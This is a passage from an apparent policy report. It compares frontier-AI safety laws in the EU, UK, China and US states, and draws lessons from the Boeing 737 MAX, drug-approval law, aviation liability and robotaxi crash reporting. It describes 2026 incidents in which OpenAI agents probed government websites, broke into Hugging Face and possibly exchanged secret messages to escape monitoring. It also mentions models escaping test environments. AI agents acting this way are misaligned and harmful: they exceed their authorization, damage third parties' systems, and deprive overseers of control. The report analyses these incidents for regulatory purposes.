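| European Union, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates | Test the model and reduce its risks; signatories of the code report to the AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code | Required by the code, with two exceptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; recall |
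| United Kingdom | Nobody | Tests by AISI if the developer agrees | None | AISI | None |
| China, since August 2023 | Providers of public services that could influence opinion | Security assessment and filing | None specific to AI models | Officials review the filing | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws |

### Whether anyone would have had to report the incidents of 2026

OpenAI agents probed US government websites in the summer of 2026, and the company disclosed this by 25 September. It's doubtful that any of these laws covered the incident, so their deadlines probably didn't apply.

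SB 53 was in force, but probing a website causes no deaths and nowhere near $1 billion in damage. The agents' conduct would therefore count as a critical safety incident only if they had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use essentially the same definition, so their shorter reporting deadlines would have made no difference even if their laws had already applied.

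The EU's code defines incidents more widely and sets four deadlines for reporting them, according to CSIS. A developer has two days to report that its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days if the model was involved in a serious breach of computer security, and ten days if someone died. It has fifteen days to report serious harm to people's health, rights or property, or to the environment. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved.

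Probing that never got into a system probably isn't a serious breach. If it was one, a report on 25 September would have been on time only if OpenAI had learned of the probing on 20 September or later. That date would be 22 September under a 72-hour deadline and 10 September under California's 15-day deadline. The United Kingdom requires no report. China's general cybersecurity rules give operators of critical infrastructure as little as one hour to report a serious incident, but they are written for organisations reporting incidents on their own networks.

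The attack on Hugging Face is a stronger candidate, because the agents did break in. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its own agents were the likely attackers. The EU's code would have required a report by 25 July because the attack was a serious cybersecurity breach, though OpenAI could have argued that the code didn't apply to an internal test, and the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone. California's law, the leading American law on the subject, would have required a report by 4 August if the attack was a critical safety incident. It may have been one if the agents exchanged secret messages as a way of deceiving OpenAI to escape its monitoring. If they simply used a channel that OpenAI had failed to close, the attack didn't qualify, even though it was a mass break-in at another company.

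Widening the definition would do more to fix this than shortening the deadline. Legislators could extend the definition to any case in which a developer's own agent enters someone else's computers without authorisation, whether or not anyone is hurt.

### Evidence that these duties changed testing

There is little so far. SB 53 is less than a year old, the European Commission has had its powers for four months, and the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect.

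Most of the rules also copy what leading developers already did. In SB 53, California's legislature acknowledged that the major companies had made safety frameworks standard practice, and objected only to inconsistent reporting. CSIS finds that, across the states, bills close to industry practice passed and stricter ones failed. In 2025, researchers at Oxford found a great deal of overlap between companies' existing frameworks and the EU's code. Such rules can stop companies from weakening their practices and bring less careful developers up to the level of the rest, but they would change little for the most careful developers.

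The clearest effects of these laws are on documents, such as the safety frameworks that xAI and others updated as legal deadlines approached. Testing could also have improved, since the Future of Life Institute found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. A later rise in that number would be consistent with the laws working, but models also became more dangerous in the same period, which gave companies a reason to test them regardless of the law.

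The timing of a disclosure also doesn't show whether a particular law caused it. Google published its system card for Gemini 3 Pro on launch day, six weeks before California's SB 53 took effect. That could mean the law was unnecessary, but it could equally mean that Google was preparing for it, or responding to the EU's code or to the British lawmakers who had criticised its earlier delay. A developer usually trains one model, tests it once and posts one system card worldwide, so a reader in Texas benefits from a California or EU rule, and researchers have no unaffected group for comparison.

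The best evidence that outside testing has changed a safeguard comes from the UK, which imposes no duties on developers. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online, and that it had made changes as a result. This supports the case for voluntary testing when the tester is as capable as AISI and the developer is willing, but it isn't evidence about developers that don't give AISI access.

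The effect of a duty is easier to see in China, because it pushes companies to do something they might not do otherwise. Chinese chatbots routinely refuse or deflect questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown, which helps them pass the assessment. They don't appear to have become equally good at refusing requests from criminals. When CAISI tested DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the most secure one complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI is part of a government that wants American models to win, which is a reason for some caution about the exact gap.

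## What happened when other industries' safety rules were loosened or tightened

The laws on frontier models are too new to have produced much evidence, so people on all sides of the debate compare AI with older industries. Hassett compared model releases with drug approvals, and Castro cited the years that aviation officials spend reviewing a new aircraft. In aviation, medicine and automated driving, governments have let manufacturers approve their own work, required approval before sale, limited lawsuits, and ordered companies to report crashes, and researchers have measured some of the results. Two of the cases, the Boeing 737 MAX and the robotaxi company Cruise, attracted attention because something went badly wrong, so neither is typical of its industry.

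### Boeing staff who acted for the regulator

An airliner needs a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) before it can carry passengers. The FAA has too few engineers to check every part of a new design, so it lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. They are supposed to judge as the FAA would, but the manufacturer pays them. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw roughly 1,500 such employees.

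In March 2017 the FAA approved the first 737 MAX by amending an existing certificate. The aircraft was the twelfth derivative of the 737, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. The software relied on a single sensor. Boeing wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to switch to the MAX without simulator training, which gave it a reason to present MCAS as a minor change.

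Boeing didn't pass on two facts about its MCAS software that might have changed the FAA's decisions. A Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing had assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would respond in about four seconds. In 2016, Boeing let MCAS move the aircraft's tail surface about four times as far as first planned. The FAA officials responsible for pilot training didn't know about this change when they agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

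A faulty sensor reading set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and on an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 189 and 157 people respectively, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

After an 18-month investigation, the House committee blamed Boeing's engineering assumptions and lack of openness, along with "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). Business Jet Traveler reported that Boeing was wrong about how quickly pilots would react, among other assumptions.

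Congress kept the delegation system but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without the pilot's input. The FAA approves the individual employees who act for it, and managers who put improper pressure on them face fines. The Act also set up an expert panel, which reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reduced but not eliminated the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, because managers could still affect their pay and their chances of being laid off.

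An investigation of one aircraft can show how a warning got lost, but not whether delegation makes flying more dangerous. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while air travel became much safer. Government engineers doing all the work might also have missed the fault, especially if Boeing had withheld the same test result from them.

The Boeing 737 MAX case mostly supports the argument for binding duties, because it shows why an outside checker needs the original test records as well as the company's summary of them. The FRONTIER Act would give its verifiers that access, and they would work for a separate organisation, though the developer would choose it. But Boeing also had to test the MAX and wait for government approval, and neither requirement prevented the crashes.

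The 737 MAX case also weakens the claim that reputation and liability are enough to make a company careful. Boeing could expect enormous losses if its aircraft crashed, but its managers still didn't disclose the problem, perhaps because they thought a crash very unlikely. The grounding of the MAX cost the company more than $20 billion, and in January 2021 it agreed to pay over $2.5 billion to settle a criminal charge of deceiving the FAA.

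### What the 1962 drug law cost

Before 1962, an American drug company had to send the Food and Drug Administration evidence that a new medicine was safe. It could normally start selling the medicine 60 days later unless the agency objected. Congress changed this after thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects abroad. Under the 1962 amendments, companies also had to prove that a drug worked, and they could not sell it until the agency approved it.

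Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, used the pattern of earlier years to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the 1962 drug amendments. Companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970, a fall of 62%. He then compared the benefits patients lost on effective drugs with the money they saved by not buying ineffective ones. The losses were much larger, and he put the net cost at the equivalent of a 5–10% tax on all drug purchases.

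He also estimated that the amendments doubled the cost of developing a drug and that their net cost in preventable sickness and death was $300–400 million a year, according to a sympathetic magazine profile (Reason's *Spotlight* (1976)).

Many people in drug policy did not welcome these estimates. An essay available from the Cato Institute describes the reception of such work as "exceedingly chilly". Economists debated it too, beginning with a comment by McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) in the same journal under the same title.

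Peltzman judged how much a drug was worth partly by what people bought. If doctors and patients can't tell that a drug is useless, they will keep buying it and it will look valuable. He checked his results against expert evaluations, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Counting new drugs can also mislead, because it gives a near-copy of an existing medicine the same weight as a breakthrough.

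Drug innovation also slowed in 1960s Britain, where the American law didn't apply, so some of the American slowdown probably had other causes, such as chemists having already found the easier drugs. But innovation slowed less in Britain, which suggests that the law did real damage to it in America.

Peltzman's work is the best evidence here in favor of fewer requirements. He measured a loss that is easy to overlook, because patients rarely know about a drug that a company never developed. But his findings apply less directly to the AI bills now before Congress. Much of that loss came from requiring companies to prove that their products worked, and none of the bills would make a developer prove that its model is useful.

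The thalidomide case is a closer comparison, because the drug law at the time resembled the American AI Security Act. Both let a company release its product if the reviewing agency, the FDA for drugs and the NSA for AI models, missed its deadline. The FDA could review drugs only for safety, but it still kept thalidomide off the American market. That depended on a determined reviewer who kept asking for better evidence that the drug was safe.

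### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Congress later tried to speed up drug reviews. Under a 1992 law, companies pay fees that the FDA uses to hire reviewers, and the FDA aims to decide within a set time. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that the 2008 target was ten months for 90% of new drugs, or six months for priority ones. It also reports that average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001.

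*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008), by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared drugs that the agency approved in the two months before these deadlines with drugs it approved at other times. In the figures first published, drugs in the deadline group had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving a "black box" warning, the agency's most serious kind.

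Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimate is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio of withdrawal ran from 1.3 to 27.8. If 2% of the other drugs had been withdrawn, the best estimate would imply a withdrawal rate of about 10% for the deadline group, with a range of 2.6% to 36%.

The agency denied that pressure to meet deadlines was linked to safety problems, according to the Pink Sheet's *Drug Review*. Reviewers may approve the easy cases early and spend longest on the doubtful ones, so drugs approved near the deadline could be riskier even if nobody rushed. The study didn't measure how many patients benefited from getting medicines sooner.

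Even with these doubts, the study is a reason to be careful about setting short deadlines in response to complaints about delay. The very short reviews that Krishna wants would suit developers, but an NSA team with 30 days and too few staff might approve a model it hadn't finished testing. The team could face more pressure than the drug agency does, because a drug doesn't go on sale when that agency misses a deadline. Congress could reduce this problem by letting the NSA extend a review more than once if it gave its reasons in writing.

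### Lawsuits over old aircraft

American sales of small aircraft fell from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, and manufacturers blamed the cost of lawsuits, including those over planes that had been flying for decades. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 ended most product-liability claims against manufacturers over small aircraft that were at least 18 years old.

In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (2012), Helland and Tabarrok used the 18-year limit to test how liability affects accidents. Manufacturers no longer controlled aircraft that old, so they could hardly have changed how safe the aircraft were in response to the Act. Any change in accidents at the cut-off therefore probably came from owners and pilots, as Tabarrok explained in *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013).

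The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6% when aircraft manufacturers stopped being liable. Helland and Tabarrok attribute the drop to pilots and owners taking more care once they or their families could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer. Owners retired older aircraft, and pilots made fewer night flights, wore seat belts more often and filed more flight plans, according to a passage quoted in Mother Jones (2013).

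Much of the improvement came from flying less or avoiding riskier flights. A flight that doesn't happen can't crash, but the people who would have taken it lose the benefit of the trip. As an invented example, if owners had flown 8% fewer hours, a 13.6% fall in accidents would mean that each hour of flying had become only about 6% safer.

The study also provides limited evidence about pre-release testing because its design depends on the manufacturers being unable to redesign the aircraft. It can't show whether the threat of lawsuits had made them test those aircraft more carefully decades earlier, or whether the Act made them test new ones less.

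Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found another way liability could have made flying more dangerous. Manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, which reduced sales of new aircraft by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes, and the ageing fleet raised the accident rate by 25–35% between 1981 and 2000. Higher prices also led some buyers to choose homebuilt aircraft, which crash more often. Their estimate depends on how much of the fall in sales was due to liability, since high interest rates and fuel prices would also have discouraged people from buying aircraft in the early 1980s.

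Both papers support the case against broad liability by showing that making a manufacturer pay can lead customers to take less care, or to keep using a more dangerous product. Something similar could happen with AI if lawsuits made American models expensive and customers switched to foreign open-weight models with weaker safeguards. The problem of ageing products applies less well to AI. An old aircraft is usually more dangerous than a new one, but an old AI model may be safer because it is less capable.

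### Crash reports for automated vehicles

In June 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) ordered companies to report crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems or Level 2 driver assistance. An automated driving system does all the driving under at least some conditions, whereas Level 2 assistance can steer and control speed together while a human driver stays alert. The agency didn't need a new law because Congress had already given it the power to demand safety information from carmakers.

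NHTSA relaxed the order slightly in 2023 by giving companies five days to report less serious crashes (Walters and Watkins, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*, 2023). It relaxed the order further in June 2025. The table compares the original terms in NHTSA's *Standing General Order for Level 2 ADAS/ADS Incident Reporting* (2021) with those in its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025).

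| | 2021 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day, with an update on the tenth day | Five days, with monthly updates if important facts change |
| Tow-away with no injury or other trigger | Serious for both kinds of vehicle | Serious only for automated driving systems |
| Other crashes of automated driving systems | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the vehicle crashed alone or struck something |
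| A month with no crashes | Company must confirm this | No report |
| Several companies responsible for one vehicle | Each reports | One report is normally enough |
| Maximum penalty | $22,992 a day, up to about $115 million | $27,874 a day, up to about $139 million |

Peter Simshauser, NHTSA's chief counsel, said the changes would let companies "spend less time on unnecessary process while still advancing safety", according to FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025). A company no longer has to report a small dent that another car gives its stationary robotaxi, but it still has to report deaths, injuries that need hospital treatment and collisions with pedestrians. The Trump administration kept this reporting duty for automated vehicles in the same year that it ended one for frontier models.

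Two features of the order would be useful in an AI law. It covers prototypes on public roads, so a company can't avoid reporting a crash by calling the trip a test. The time limit for reporting also starts as soon as the company hears of an alleged crash from any source, including the press, even if the report is unverified. Under a similar rule for AI developers, OpenAI's time limit for reporting the RubyGems attack would have started no later than when it heard that outside researchers had linked its agents to the attack.

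It's hard to tell whether NHTSA's crash-reporting order has made automated vehicles safer. Companies have had to report crashes since soon after these vehicles began carrying passengers, so there is no long earlier period to compare. NHTSA also warns that several companies may report the same crash with different details. In June 2025 it changed the data fields and narrowed the reporting rules, so a later fall in reports could be due to safer driving or to the narrower rules.

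The reporting duty also misses some dangers because it applies only after a crash. In July 2026 NHTSA warned developers that driverless vehicles had blocked ambulances and driven into emergency scenes, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). If a car delays an ambulance without crashing, the order doesn't require its operator to report it. California's AI law has a similar gap, since an AI agent's break-in at another company may not count as an incident.

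### Cruise's incomplete report

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* says Cruise gave the agency a video the next day that included what happened after the impact. But the written report Cruise filed that day and its ten-day update both left out the dragging. Cruise first described the dragging in a report on 3 November. NHTSA asserted that the company had known about it all along. When Cruise reviewed its earlier reports, it found four others that needed more detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries.

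In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, little more than 1% of the maximum penalty. It also had to submit a plan to improve its reporting and, for two years, report regularly to the agency on its software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. California's utilities commission had already fined it $112,500, and the pedestrian reportedly received between $8 million and $12 million, according to SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). In November 2024 Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

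The three fines came to about $2.1 million, which is small for a company of Cruise's size. Losing access to its market cost Cruise much more. ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024) reported that California revoked Cruise's licence to carry passengers without a driver, and that Cruise suspended driverless trips nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion.

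The Cruise case supports binding duties, but mainly those that let a regulator stop a company from operating. Most of the pressure on Cruise came from a state permit, and the US has no such permit for frontier models. However, nobody can separate the effect of Cruise's incomplete report from that of the crash. California might have acted even if Cruise had fully described the crash on the first day, and General Motors had other reasons to doubt that robotaxis would make money.

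Officials enforcing an AI reporting duty would need evidence to check companies' reports against, because a company can meet its deadline and still leave out the worst part of an incident. NHTSA could compare Cruise's written account with a video. To investigate an AI agent, officials would need its full activity logs and people who can interpret them.

### Tests and accident counts

These industries differ from AI in ways that affect how far the results apply.

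| | Agreed tests before sale | How often the product changes | Harm that researchers can count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliners | Yes, for most parts | A new version every few years | Crashes and deaths |
| Medicines | Yes, clinical trials | Rarely after approval | Withdrawals, warnings and side effects |
| Small aircraft over 18 years old | Yes, when new | Hardly at all | Accidents |
| Automated vehicles | Not yet | Frequent software updates | Crashes |
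| Frontier models | Few | New models every few months | Break-ins and individual injuries, but no catastrophe |

Automated vehicles are the closest match to frontier models. NHTSA still plans to look for tests of automated driving that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to the Office of Management and Budget's list of planned rules. It has required crash reports for years without such tests, which suggests that Congress could require AI incident reports before there are agreed tests for AI models.

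A bigger obstacle is that there are too few AI models and accidents to compare. Carpenter and his colleagues could study deadlines because the FDA had approved many drugs and some had turned out to have safety problems. Suppose 1% of frontier models would cause a catastrophe and a testing law cut this to 0.5%. Researchers would need about 4,700 models released under the law and another 4,700 released without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Developers have released only a few dozen frontier models.

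Researchers can learn faster by studying smaller failures. They would need only about 40 simulated runs of each model to detect a difference as large as the one AISI found between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Aviation also learns from near misses. NASA has collected confidential reports of them since 1976, and the FAA generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report unintentional violations. A similar system for AI could collect reports of models escaping test environments, though researchers would still have to show that fewer small failures mean a lower risk of catastrophe.

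Rapid change also makes any approval less reliable. Boeing's aircraft change much more slowly than AI models, but officials still approved the 737 MAX partly because it resembled earlier aircraft, and the danger lay in something new. The EU code has an exception from outside testing for models that resemble safe ones. The 737 MAX is a good reason to interpret that exception narrowly, since the company that benefits from the comparison also knows most about the differences.

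### People who can't protect themselves

The fall in aircraft accidents after 1994 depended on pilots being able to reduce their own risk. Some of an AI developer's customers can do the same. A company that couldn't sue a developer over a misbehaving agent might give the agent access to fewer files, or have an employee approve its payments. For harm that customers can reduce themselves, Helland and Tabarrok's result gives some support to limiting liability.

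A company can do little to protect itself from an AI agent it never used. Hugging Face could improve its own security, but it had no say in how OpenAI ran its test. People exposed to an artificial pathogen could do even less. If developers paid less for such harm, they would have less reason to test their models, and the victims couldn't make up for that by taking more care.

Congress recognised this difference in the 1994 Act. People who were not aboard the aircraft can still sue the manufacturer, however old the aircraft is. The manufacturer also loses its protection if it knowingly withheld required safety information from the FAA that was connected to the accident. A safe harbour for AI developers could include both exceptions. Outsiders could still claim compensation, and a developer that hid a bad test result from the government couldn't use the safe harbour against people harmed by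 the flaw the test had revealed.
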